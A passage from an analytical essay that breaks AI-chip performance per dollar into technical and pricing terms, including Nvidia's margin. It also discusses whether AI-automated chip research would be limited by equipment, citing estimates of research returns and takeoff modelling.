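$$\frac{\text{performance}}{\text{price}} = \frac{\text{performance}}{\text{transistor}} \times \frac{\text{transistors}}{\text{area}} \times \frac{\text{area}}{\text{production cost}} \times \frac{\text{production cost}}{\text{price}}$$

This makes it harder to mistake a change in Nvidia's pricing for a change in technology. For example, performance per transistor has risen about 15 percent a year since 2017, and density estimates for TSMC's nodes imply that transistor density rises about 7 percent a year from N5 to A16. If Nvidia's margin stays constant and production cost per unit of area stays level, as it roughly did between the H100 and the B200, these gains together raise performance per dollar by 23 percent a year.

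If Nvidia's gross margin on these chips then falls from 80 to 60 percent, the price drops from 5 times the production cost to 2.5 times. That doubles performance per dollar once. Spread over ten years, the doubling raises the yearly gain from 23 to 32 percent, after which the gain returns to 23 percent. Some fall in margins is plausible, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's performance lead over other companies is narrowing, though not by enough to force a major shift in the market.

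Extrapolating each term from time alone hides its dependence on research. Density has kept rising because companies have kept spending more on manufacturing research, and AI chips now provide much of the revenue that pays for it. If AI companies stopped increasing their purchases, research budgets could level off, unless buyers of phones and other products made up the difference. With an r of 5.2 and constant yearly research spending, growth in performance per dollar would slow from 28 to 18 percent a year over a decade.

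To represent this, a model would need a separate r for each technical term, but company accounts rarely separate research by the kind of improvement it produced. Using separate terms also makes it easy to leave out large future gains, as a model written in 2016 could have left out matrix units.

The margin is the most useful term to separate, because it isn't a product of chip research and can't keep falling for long. A model could use a single r for performance per dollar of production cost and make a separate assumption about prices. This approach would need much less data than a full breakdown.

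### Whether an AI research surge would resemble the past

All these estimates of r come from decades when research grew by about 10 percent a year or less, and researchers, equipment and factories grew together. AI could multiply research labour without multiplying equipment and factories.

Suppose AI increases the thinking that goes into chip research 100-fold, while equipment stays the same and thinking initially accounts for 60 percent of the inputs. The calculation that turned 5 into 3 assumes thinking can replace equipment fairly easily, so total research input rises by 100<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 16-fold. If equipment is harder to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, total input rises only about 2.5-fold, and even unlimited thinking would raise it hardly any further. We can't tell from past data which assumption is closer to the truth, because equipment never stayed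 fixed while the number of researchers grew rapidly. The *Takeoff speeds report* does include research equipment as a separate input that can limit progress.

Equipment matters because chip research depends on physical experiments. Engineers can use simulation to find a promising transistor design, but they still have to make the transistor, measure it and work out why parts of the wafer failed. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate chip research later than software research, partly for this reason and partly because experienced researchers pass on much of their specialised knowledge in person, which leaves little for an AI system to train on. They also note that a new chip design can go into production much sooner than an improvement to an EUV machine, which ASML has to build and a factory has to install.

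An early surge in automated research would go mainly into chip design, where engineers can't repeat many of the recent gains. Returns to research (r) could be lower in the first years than the historical average, even with much more effort, unless AI finds a new design improvement as large as the matrix unit.

Speed is the main reason to expect AI research to do better than the same amount of human research. With a λ of two thirds, 1,000 times as many researchers make progress only 100 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. A single team that thinks 1,000 times as fast avoids that loss, because it can build on each result before starting the next project, so it achieves ten times as much as the larger workforce. Davidson includes this tenfold advantage in his model. The advantage would be smaller in chip research wherever the faster team has to wait for wafers.

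The closest precedents involve people changing fields. Davidson notes that the number of papers on Covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, though he doubts that the new authors contributed nearly as much as established experts. Researchers can evidently redirect their efforts very quickly when they have a strong enough reason, but the number of papers doesn't measure how much progress they made.
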